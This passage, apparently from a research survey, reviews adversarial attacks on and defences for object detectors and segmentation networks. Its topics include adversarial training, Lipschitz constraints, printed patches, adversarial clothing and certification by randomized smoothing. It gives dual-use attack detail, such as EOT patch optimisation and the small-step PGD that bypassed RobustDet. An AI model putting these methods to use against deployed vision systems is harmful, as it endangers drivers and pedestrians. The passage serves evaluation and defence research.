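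The gains were small. CWAT scored 14.2% mAP on COCO under ten steps of PGD on the classification loss, compared with 13.0% for a re-implementation of Zhang and Wang's method. On VOC the scores were 22.4% and 22.1%, and a version that capped the losses without balancing the classes scored 22.9%. This fits the method's purpose of balancing classes, since most VOC images contain few of them. In Li and colleagues' tests on VOC, CWAT scored within half a point of training on the total loss under the same attack.

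### RobustDet and the size of the attack's steps

All these methods made detectors much less accurate on clean images. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) blamed a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. When they trained a detector from Zhang and Wang's method a little further on clean images, its loss rose on most attacked images. Further training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and the increase was larger.

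Their detector, RobustDet, therefore processes the two kinds of image with different filters. A small network called a discriminator first examines the image and outputs $M$ weights, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$, which add up to 1. Each adapted convolutional layer has $M$ sets of filters and applies a mixture of them:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

The discriminator learns to give similar weights to images of the same kind and different weights to clean and attacked images. A further component trains the detector to extract features from which a decoder can rebuild the clean image. DDC-AT earlier used a similar separation for segmentation.

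In the published results on VOC, RobustDet scored 75.4% mAP on clean images, only 2.1 points below an undefended SSD, and 41.5% under a 20-step attack on the classification loss. The component that rebuilds the image raised the score under this attack to 45.9%.

Li and colleagues then attacked the released RobustDet model with the original code and the same budget of 8/255. They changed only PGD's step size, from 8/255 to 2/255. RobustDet's score under the attack on classification fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% scored by their undefended SSD. Under the attack on localisation, RobustDet scored 3.9% and the undefended model 5.3%.

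They found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so attacks that took several small steps could get past it. The way PGD changes pixels may explain why step size matters. If the step is as large as the budget and the attack starts from the original image, each pixel value can end up only 8 levels higher, 8 levels lower or unchanged (apart from values near black or white). Steps of 2 levels also allow values in between. A discriminator trained only on the coarser pattern may mistake an image with the finer one for a clean image, and the detector then uses filters that have learned little about attacks.

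Dong and colleagues had varied the number of attack steps from 5 to 20 and found that RobustDet remained robust, but adding steps couldn't reveal the problem because the step size was unsuitable. In their 2026 work on multi-task consistency, Chen and colleagues still cite the original scores as evidence that RobustDet is more accurate under attack than both CWAT and Zhang and Wang's method.

### The backbone matters more than the detector

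Li and colleagues argued that the earlier methods had neglected the backbone. Zhang and Wang trained their backbone from scratch, and others started from a backbone pretrained on clean images. Li and colleagues instead started from an adversarially trained ImageNet backbone, as PIR-AT does for segmentation. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, reusing gradients to keep the computation close to that of normal training.

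The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN on VOC at 8/255. Each cell gives mAP on clean images, then under attacks on the classification loss and the localisation loss.

| Training attack | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 / 18.2 / 39.7 | 70.0 / 30.8 / 51.4 |
| CWAT | 58.2 / 19.1 / 39.8 | 69.0 / 32.2 / 51.7 |
| Total loss | 58.5 / 19.0 / 40.3 | 69.7 / 32.2 / 51.8 |

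The robust backbone raised scores by at least about 12 points under the attack on classification and by about 11 points on clean images. The choice of training attack changed scores by less than 2 points.

The results in the right-hand column also benefit from a different optimiser and a lower learning rate for the backbone. When Li and colleagues changed only the backbone, the detector trained on the total loss scored 64.7% on clean images and 29.0% under the attack on classification, so the backbone accounts for most of the gain. The backbone keeps more of its resistance when its learning rate is low. With the new optimiser, the score under attack was 21.2% at the full learning rate, 30.0% with the backbone frozen, and 32.2% at a tenth of the full rate.

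Ten times as much adversarial training from an ordinary backbone improved results only slightly and did not make up for the lack of a robust one. With a robust backbone, full ten-step PGD training scored about the same as the gradient-reusing method but took far longer.

Li and colleagues next compared three very different detectors on COCO, with a budget of 4/255. All three were adversarially trained on the total loss. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 before and after an attack on the classification loss.

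| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 41.2 → 18.6 | 49.3 → 25.5 | 55.4 → 32.4 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 35.6 → 17.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 | 53.8 → 31.7 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 44.8 → 18.4 | 49.1 → 27.7 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

With the same backbone, the three detectors differed by at most 2.5 points under attack. Robust pretraining of the ResNet-50 added 6.9 to 9.3 points, and switching to the newer ConvNeXt-T added another 4.3 to 6.9.

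ConvNeXt-T also improved accuracy on clean images, so its advantage isn't due to robustness alone. A better-controlled comparison used two ConvNeXt-T backbones with different adversarial pretraining, which correctly classified 44.4% and 48.8% of ImageNet images under attack. Detectors built on the more robust backbone scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under attack.

A possible explanation is that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers of a network, so it is easier to suppress early. Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier. The network classified 38.6% of attacked images correctly when they applied adversarial training only to its first half, and 9.9% when they applied it only to the second half. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because both halves would be part of a detector's backbone.

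Attacks still reduced precision more on small objects than on large ones. With the robust ResNet-50, the three detectors kept 54–55% of their average precision on large objects under attack, but only 37–42% on small ones. Halmosi and colleagues suspected a similar size bias in PIR-AT's segmentation models.

Li and colleagues also moved computation from the later parts of the detectors to the backbone, which raised scores under attack by 0.8 to 1.6 points without slowing the detectors. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later used an adversarially pretrained backbone to train detectors against visible patches.

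### Limiting how fast the output can change

Adversarial training prepares a detector mainly for attacks like those in its training. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead restrict how strongly the network can react to any small change. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if, for every image $x$ and perturbation δ,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

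The double bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If $K$ is 1, a perturbation of length 3 changes the output by at most 3, whichever attack produced the perturbation.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, but the product of the layers' constants gives an upper limit. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each could amplify a perturbation up to 1,024 times. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. For a convolutional layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input.

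LipSSD keeps all the singular values close to 1, because capping only the largest would let the others shrink, which weakens the gradients and limits what the network can learn. It also replaces SSD's activation functions and most of its pooling layers with versions that preserve the length of gradients. It leaves the layers that predict box positions unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can learn such outputs. LipSSD therefore offers no guarantee about its detections, and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

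These attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value, so the scores aren't comparable with those at 8/255. Changing every value in a 300 × 300 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 16. Lébé and colleagues used limits of 3 and 5 on VOC, which are much smaller overall, although an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

At a budget of 3, the attack on the classification loss reduced an ordinary SSD's mAP from 78.7% to 1.8%. LipSSD, without adversarial training, fell from 56.6% to 16.6%. A looser version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs, which raises the network's Lipschitz constant. It scored 65.1% on clean images and 7.4% under the attack. The constraint lowered clean mAP by about 22 points in the strict version and 14 in the looser one.

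The next table shows the effect of adding Zhang and Wang's training method, at a budget of 5. The last three attacks come from TOG.

| Model | Clean | Classification | Localisation | DAG | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
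| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training alone was far more effective than the looser constraint alone, with almost the same clean accuracy. Combining them slightly lowered the scores under the two attacks used in training but raised them under the other four, by 1.6 points for vanishing up to 15.3 for mislabelling. The combination also reduced clean mAP by another 2.9 points.

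The same experiments suggest that Zhang and Wang could have avoided some of their loss in clean accuracy. Zhang and Wang's SSD used batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from each training batch. Lébé and colleagues' adversarially trained SSD scored 46.6% on clean images with batch normalisation and 64.1% without it. The version with batch normalisation was also less accurate under every attack.

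The constraint reduced detection performance much less on two specialised datasets, KITTI and LARD. KITTI contains road scenes with three object classes, and LARD contains simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
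| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |

The budget here was only 1 on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, which would change each pixel value by about a seventh of one colour level if spread evenly. On KITTI, with a budget of 3, LipSSD still scored 48.9% under the attack on localisation, while SSD scored 7.0%.

Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on VOC. LipSSD is also at a disadvantage because it has to start without a pretrained backbone. Existing ones don't satisfy the constraint, so it can't use the robust backbones that helped Li and colleagues' detectors so much. Lébé and colleagues suggest pretraining a constrained backbone on ImageNet. Training LipSSD already takes about twice as long as training SSD, though the finished detector runs at normal speed.

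### How well the tests fit the defences

An adaptive attack accounts for how a particular defence works. RobustDet's original tests weren't adaptive enough to expose the weakness in its discriminator. Plain adversarial training adds no discriminator, so an attack that uses the trained detector's full gradients and a suitable step size is a reasonable adaptive test. Li and colleagues tested Zhang and Wang's method, CWAT and their own detectors this way, trying four step sizes and using the most damaging one.

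Even so, all their attacks were versions of PGD on a training loss. They left out AutoAttack because it was slow on detectors and partly specific to classification, and they had no equivalent of SEA. A stronger attack could lower all their scores, but it would be less likely to reverse the ranking of the backbones, since the robust ones did better with every detector and under all three attacks.

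Lébé and colleagues tested LipSSD more broadly, with six white-box attacks of 40 to 100 steps each, but designed none of them for a Lipschitz-constrained network. At a budget of 3 on VOC, LipSSD's score ranged from 16.6% under the attack on classification to 52.0% under the mislabelling attack. Because the score varied so much between attacks, an attack designed for LipSSD might well push it below 16.6%.

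## Printed patches in road scenes

The attacks in the previous sections alter the digital image, which an attacker outside the vehicle can rarely do. A printed patch doesn't require access to the digital image, because the camera records the pattern along with the rest of the scene. However, the patch has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

In tests on segmentation for driving, patches were much less effective on simulated streets than in digital images. Published attacks on traffic signs were much less successful against commercial systems than expected. Clothing with printed patterns has worked much better against person detectors, including those with defences against patches.

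### Optimising one pattern for many views

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) tested billboard patches on four segmentation networks. ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet are fast enough for real-time use in a car, while PSPNet is slower.

PGD computes a perturbation for one fixed image, but a billboard looks different in every frame as a car approaches. Patch attacks therefore average the loss over many views, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

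$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a,\,\eta}\left[L\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ is a street image, $a$ is a random change in the patch's appearance (such as its brightness), and $\eta$ is the patch's position and size. The image $\tilde{x}$ is $x$ with the altered patch pasted in, $f(\tilde{x})$ is the network's output, and $y$ is the correct labelling. Each update follows the gradient summed over many images and transformations, so a detail that helps in only one view has little influence on the patch. As with a universal perturbation, the same finished patch is used on all images.

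Plain cross-entropy is a poor loss for this attack, for the same reason that it is poor for PGD on segmentation models: pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient. Pixels inside the patch are a further distraction, since the attacker gains nothing by mislabelling the billboard itself. Nesti and colleagues ignore those pixels and split the rest into correctly labelled ones, with total loss $L_c$, and mislabelled ones, with total loss $L_w$. The update direction is

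$$g = \gamma\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L_c}{\|\nabla_\delta L_c\|_2} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L_w}{\|\nabla_\delta L_w\|_2}$$

Dividing each gradient by its length prevents the misclassified pixels from dominating just because their gradient is larger. The weight γ on the correctly classified pixels is their share of all pixels outside the patch, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as that share drops from 90% to 40%. SegPGD shifts the weights similarly, but according to the number of iterations instead of the attack's progress.

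In a test on ICNet, this loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images. Cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

### From Cityscapes to a real street

Nesti and colleagues tested the patches in three increasingly realistic settings. First, they pasted the patches digitally into the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Then they put them on billboards at three places in CARLA, a driving simulator that renders the patch as part of the scene. Finally, they photographed a printed poster on a real street.

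Any patch lowers accuracy somewhat because it hides what is behind it, so an optimised patch should be compared with a random one of the same size. On clean Cityscapes images, ICNet scored 78% mIoU. A random patch covering about 2% of the image lowered this to 70%, and an optimised one lowered it to 58%. The optimisation therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 points lost.

The table gives mIoU with a random patch and then with an optimised one. The simulator results are for patches designed for one billboard, using the exact positions of the camera and billboard instead of random placements.

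| Model | Cityscapes | CARLA, scene 1 | CARLA, scene 2 | CARLA, scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 70 → 58 | 51 → 48 | 64 → 61 | 63 → 59 |
| BiSeNet | 63 → 45 | 44 → 31 | 60 → 58 | 47 → 45 |
| DDRNet | 73 → 65 | 51 → 46 | 62 → 49 | 65 → 59 |
| PSPNet | 76 → 42 | – | – | – |

The optimised patch lowered the three real-time networks' scores on Cityscapes by 8 to 18 points. In the simulator, it lowered scores by 13 points in two cases and by 6 or fewer in the other seven.

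Patches made without EOT show how misleading a purely digital test can be. With a fixed position and appearance, they were the strongest patches on Cityscapes. The largest, covering about 9% of the image, reduced DDRNet's mIoU to 9%, compared with 45% for an EOT patch of the same size. In the simulator, however, patches made without EOT never lowered mIoU by more than 2 points compared with a random pattern.

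For the real street, Nesti and colleagues printed a 1 × 2 metre poster and tested it only on ICNet. Unlike a random poster, the optimised one changed ICNet's labels over a significant area around it, though not in distant parts of the scene. The effect weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. The street images had no correct labels, so this test was illustrative and produced no mIoU (supplementary material, 2022).

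The patches clearly became less effective outside digital images, but it is unclear from these experiments how much of the decline came from greater realism, because other conditions also changed between stages. The simulated billboard patch measured 3.75 × 7.5 metres, about 14 times the area of the printed poster. Nesti and colleagues also retrained the networks on simulated images, where the networks scored lower even before being attacked, and left out PSPNet, the network that suffered most on Cityscapes.

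A small drop in mIoU could still matter if the mislabeled area were important. In the simulator, parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output when the billboard was close to the camera. But the tests only scored the segmentation network's output on single frames, so they don't show whether a car using that output would steer or brake differently.

An attacker would also need to compute the patch on the right network. On Cityscapes, with a patch covering about 4% of the image, the networks' scores fell 12 to 50 points more with a patch computed on the same network than with a random patch. With a patch computed on one of the other networks, they fell only 2 to 9 points more than with a random patch. A manufacturer should therefore get some protection from keeping its model secret, as long as the model doesn't resemble one that the attacker has.

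Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the work to several patches per scene and again found that the effect was often confined to the area around them. They also added a detector for unusually strong activations inside the network, which are a symptom of a patch. The detector is a simplified version of an earlier method, which allows it to run in real time. But detecting a patch doesn't correct the labels, so the car would still need a safe way to respond.

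### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A traffic-sign recognition system finds and identifies signs in the camera image, for instance to show the driver the current speed limit. Attackers can try to hide a real sign or make the system report one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving conditions. Most other researchers tested academic models, whose code and weights are available.

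Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial systems against published attacks. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but they didn't generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have detected it. An attack that hides a sign from an academic detector counts as successful in every frame where the detector misses the sign. In a system that stores signs, a single correct detection can defeat the attack, even if the detector misses the sign in later frames.

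If a car stores the signs it detects, an attack has to hide a sign in every frame. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, the sign is in view for 30 frames, and the frames are independent. The chance of hiding it in all 30 is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but it could still be far below 90%. Storing detections could also make fake signs more effective, since the system might keep a false detection from a single frame. A car that waits for several matching frames before accepting a sign would be less vulnerable to fake signs.

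Poor transfer between models is another plausible cause, since the attacks were developed on academic models and the cars use proprietary ones. The segmentation patches also lost most of their effect on a different network.

Tests of commercial systems include parts that academic tests leave out, such as the camera, the proprietary model and any memory of earlier frames, so they are much better evidence about deployed systems than a score on Cityscapes. But when an attack fails, testers can't tell which part stopped it. The low success rate also applies only to existing attacks, and someone who had a car's model could design a stronger one.

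### PBCAT and training on patches

Person detectors have been easier to attack than commercial sign recognition, at least in research. Most defences against patches detect and remove suspicious areas, or limit unusually strong features inside the network. An attacker who knows about the defence can design a patch that does not trigger it. Adversarial training has no separate filter to evade, but the usual version trains only on small perturbations.

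PBCAT, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a detector on patches and small perturbations together. Its perturbation for each image is

$$\delta = \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g$$

The global part $\delta_g$ covers the whole image but changes each pixel value by at most 4/255. The patch part $\delta_p$ can change values by up to 64/255, and the mask $M$ confines it to small areas inside the objects' bounding boxes.

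To build the mask, PBCAT places a square patch at a random position within each object's box with 50% probability. If the patch were always in the same place, the detector could learn to infer the box's position from it. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest average gradients, where changes affect the loss most. It computes these gradients in a single backward pass, however many objects the image contains, and uses the same pass to update the detector.

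The table gives a Faster R-CNN detector's average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AdvPatch places a patch on each person in a photograph. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes of a computer-generated person with a pattern, which in AdvCaT is made to look like camouflage. All three attacks had full access to the defended detector.

| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
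|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (finds and repaints patches) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC (limits strong features) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training, small perturbations | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6% against either kind of clothing. Ordinary adversarial training did much better, even though its training images contained no patches. PBCAT did better still, and its score on clean photographs was less than one point below that of an undefended model.

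Each part of the method contributed. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence, and less than 2% against clothing. Adding the global perturbation raised the scores to 72.8% against AdvPatch, 24.9% against AdvTexture and 19.5% against AdvCaT. Selecting the squares by gradient then brought the clothing scores to about their final level. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch's width in a version with 16 squares, the score against AdvTexture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%, possibly because large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

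The benefit also varied with the detector. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, PBCAT scored 58.0% against AdvPatch, only about 4 points above the 53.9% scored with no defence. Ordinary adversarial training scored 29.9%. On the transformer-based DN-DETR, PBCAT scored 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

These tests were digital, which Li and colleagues argue is sufficient because physical attacks usually succeed less often than their digital versions. They also ran the detector on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it detected the wearers in most frames. Those videos came from the developers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so they don't show how well PBCAT would work against real clothes made specifically to defeat it.

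### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested such clothes physically but did not include PBCAT. They suspected that earlier defences had seemed effective because the test patches were small, and the results for FNC support this. With patches of the usual size, FNC kept a Faster R-CNN detector above 53% average precision, compared with 37.3% without a defence. This advantage disappeared when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and designed it to defeat FNC.

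Clothes provide a large printed area, so nobody has to carry a board. Zhang and colleagues optimised patterns on a computer-generated person seen from many angles, then had them printed and sewn into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector produced no "person" box with both a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU with the wearer above 0.5.

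The table shows the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded, so lower numbers mean a better defence. The last column is for a single set of clothes optimised against three detectors at once: one without a defence, one with adversarial training and one with FNC.

| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for adversarial training | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
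| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 50.8 | 69.5 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 71.1 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 65.6 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 46.9 | 98.4 |

Adversarial training looks excellent in the first column, where the pattern's designers had no access to the defended detector, and poor in the second, where they did. The combined clothes defeated all nine defences in most frames, although only two of those defences were used in the optimisation. SAC and NAPGuard, which use trained networks to find patches, gave exactly the same results as the undefended detector for all the clothes in the table, apparently because they didn't recognise the clothes as patches.

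The defences generally worked best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera saw less of the pattern. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Most defences improved with distance, but adversarial training got worse, which is consistent with adversarially trained detectors being weaker on small objects.

The results also weaken the case for relying on digital tests. In the digital test against the combined clothes, Jedi had the highest precision of the nine defences, at 17.2%. With real clothes it ranked fifth, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute its digital score to less realistic rendering. A defence can therefore lose its advantage in the physical world, even though physical attacks may usually be weaker than their digital versions.

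Another reason PBCAT's scores against clothing may be optimistic is that AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to resemble camouflage. Zhang and colleagues' pattern had neither restriction, which gave the optimisation more freedom. Both studies tested a Faster R-CNN detector from Li, Chen and Hu's earlier work on robust backbones. It scored 30.5% against AdvTexture and 39.6% against AdvCaT, but only 6.0% against the pattern Zhang and colleagues optimised for that detector. The studies prepared their images differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but PBCAT might also score much lower against the less restricted pattern.

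The test with real clothes on real people is strong evidence that the threat extends beyond digital images. However, it had only two wearers, used research detectors whose weights were available, and counted each frame separately. With adversarial training, the detector still found the wearer in about a third of frames. A system that tracks people over time might be able to use those detections, but the experiment didn't test one.

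### Higher-order patches

A developer can train a detector on a new patch, after which an attacker can optimise another patch against the trained detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this cycle with YOLOv10. A first-order patch attacks the original detector. Training on that patch produces a first-order detector, which a second-order patch then attacks, and so on.

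They varied how many new patches each round produced (one or three) and whether training used only the latest patches or all the earlier ones too. They measured average precision for people, averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds. The original detector scored 59% on clean images and 52% when plain grey patches covered parts of some people. Drops below 52% therefore reflect the patch's pattern and not just the area it hides.

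In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no earlier ones, optimised patches lowered precision by another 10 points on average and up to 16. Detectors from later rounds tended to resist new patches better, especially if their training included all the earlier patches. Training barely affected clean accuracy, which stayed at 58–59%. But it only partly restored accuracy under attack, since new patches still lowered the detectors' scores more than grey patches did.

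Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches on 21 undefended detectors from four generations of the YOLO family. They conclude that higher-order patches generalise better than first-order ones, but the patches did not get steadily stronger with each order. When training included all earlier patches, later patches tended to lower the 21 detectors' scores further, though unevenly. When training used only the latest patches, second-order patches were much stronger than first-order ones, but patches after that tended to get weaker. These later patches may have become too specialised in attacking hardened detectors, whose internal features differ from those of ordinary ones.

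Their other conclusion, that adversarial training alone is not enough, applies to a fairly weak form of it. They trained their detectors on a fixed set of finished patches, at most 15 by the last round, while PBCAT keeps updating its perturbations during training. The detectors also had no robust backbone to start from. Li and colleagues left YOLO detectors out of their PBCAT tests because nobody had published an adversarially trained backbone for them.

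The experiments were digital and covered only people, so they don't measure how well printed patches would work in front of a camera. They are most relevant to products built on public YOLO weights, because an attacker can obtain the same weights or very similar ones. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, which limited the number of rounds. The results don't show whether the cycle would eventually favour the attacker or the developer. Certified defences, such as those in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), are meant to avoid the cycle by proving that no patch up to a given size can change certain labels.

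## SegCertify, guarantees for single pixels and checks on whole outputs

The robustness scores in the previous sections come from running attacks, so a stronger attack could always lower them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given output. Certificates for segmentation can cover most pixels of a street scene, but only against very small perturbations, and those for object detection cover much less. An alternative that takes less computation, but offers no proof, compares a model's many outputs with one another and raises an alarm if they are inconsistent.

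### Adding noise and taking a vote

Many of these certificates use randomized smoothing, which began as a method for image classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier, repeats this many times and outputs the most common label.

The vote can change only gradually as the image changes, because the noisy copies of two similar images are also similar. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy of image $x$ a particular label. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use a known result that limits how far a perturbation δ can lower it:

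$$\Phi^{-1}(p(x+\delta)) \ge \Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.674$. The label keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is above zero, which gives the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$$

With σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 75%, the radius is 0.17, measured as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation with pixel values from 0 to 1. Because $p(x)$ can't be computed exactly, the method estimates it from samples, with a small chance of error, such as 0.001.

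### Why one unstable pixel spoils a joint guarantee

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) extended randomized smoothing to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. They first considered two simple approaches, both of which fail.

One approach is to treat the complete set of labels for an image as a single class and take a majority vote across noisy copies of the image. Suppose each of the 2,097,152 pixels in a Cityscapes image keeps its label in 99.9999% of noisy copies, independently of the others. All of them would keep their labels in only 12% of copies, so no complete labelling would win a majority.

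Another approach is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius for the whole image. A single pixel on the edge of the pavement that switches between two labels would then reduce the radius to zero.

Their algorithm, SegCertify, avoids both problems by abstaining on unstable pixels. It certifies a pixel only if its vote share exceeds a threshold τ, usually 0.75:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies, typically 10, and take each pixel's most common label as a guess.
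2. Run it on $n$ new copies, typically 100, and count how often each pixel gets the guessed label. Using new copies keeps the guess from biasing the count.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high if the true vote share were only τ.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and abstain on every pixel without enough evidence.

All certified pixels share the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. An attack within that radius can lower the vote share of a pixel's certified label from τ to one half but no further, so another label can't win. A new run of SegCertify on the attacked image might still abstain on that pixel.

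### Two million tests at once

If each pixel's test had a 0.001 chance of error, SegCertify could wrongly certify about 2,100 pixels in one Cityscapes image. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one wrong certificate below 0.001.

The correction costs less than one might expect. If all $n$ samples agree, the p-value at a threshold of 0.75 is $0.75^n$. A single label needs

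$$0.75^n \le 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 25$$

and a label that is one of 2,097,152 needs

$$0.75^n \le \frac{0.001}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 75$$

Two million times as many tests therefore need only three times as many samples, because the p-value shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. With 100 samples, a pixel can disagree with its guessed label in two of them and still pass. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.17 to 0.41 at the same noise level, but requires at least 419 samples.

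Fischer and colleagues preferred the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.001/N, the next with 0.001/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. On Cityscapes it usually raised certified accuracy by about 0.2 points or less, with a largest gain of 1.25 points.

### How much SegCertify can certify

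The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images with HRNet, a convolutional segmentation network. Certified accuracy is the percentage of pixels whose label is both correct and certified. The mIoU is computed per image. Each SegCertify row uses a network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25.

| Method | Image scale | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
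| Ordinary network | Full | – | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Network trained with noise | Full | – | 91% | 57% | 0% | 0.5 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25 | Full | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.5 | Full | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.5 | Half | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | Quarter | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training with noise, before any certification. Abstentions reduce accuracy only slightly because they fall mainly on pixels the network already gets wrong or the benchmark ignores. Shrinking the image before segmentation helps at higher noise levels because it averages out some of the noise. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, the best certified accuracy was 55%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network at the same scale.

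The radius of 0.17 is tiny for images of this size. Changing every colour value in a Cityscapes image by one level out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 9.8, so a perturbation of length 0.17, spread evenly, would change each value by about a sixtieth of a level. The certificate therefore doesn't cover attacks such as SEA, which can change every pixel value by a full level or more. It also guarantees only that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

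### Newer certificates for segmentation

More recent methods try to reduce abstentions, shorten the running time or relax the limits on the perturbation. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends SegCertify with a hierarchy of classes. A pixel whose prediction switches between "car" and "truck" could still be certified for a broader class such as "vehicle".

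Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, need only one run of the network. They designed a version of DeepLabV3 with a known limit on its Lipschitz constant $L$, so a perturbation of length ε can move all the class scores together by at most $L\varepsilon$. To change a pixel's label, an attacker has to close the gap between its two highest scores. That gap gives each correctly labelled pixel $i$ its own radius:

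$$R_i = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

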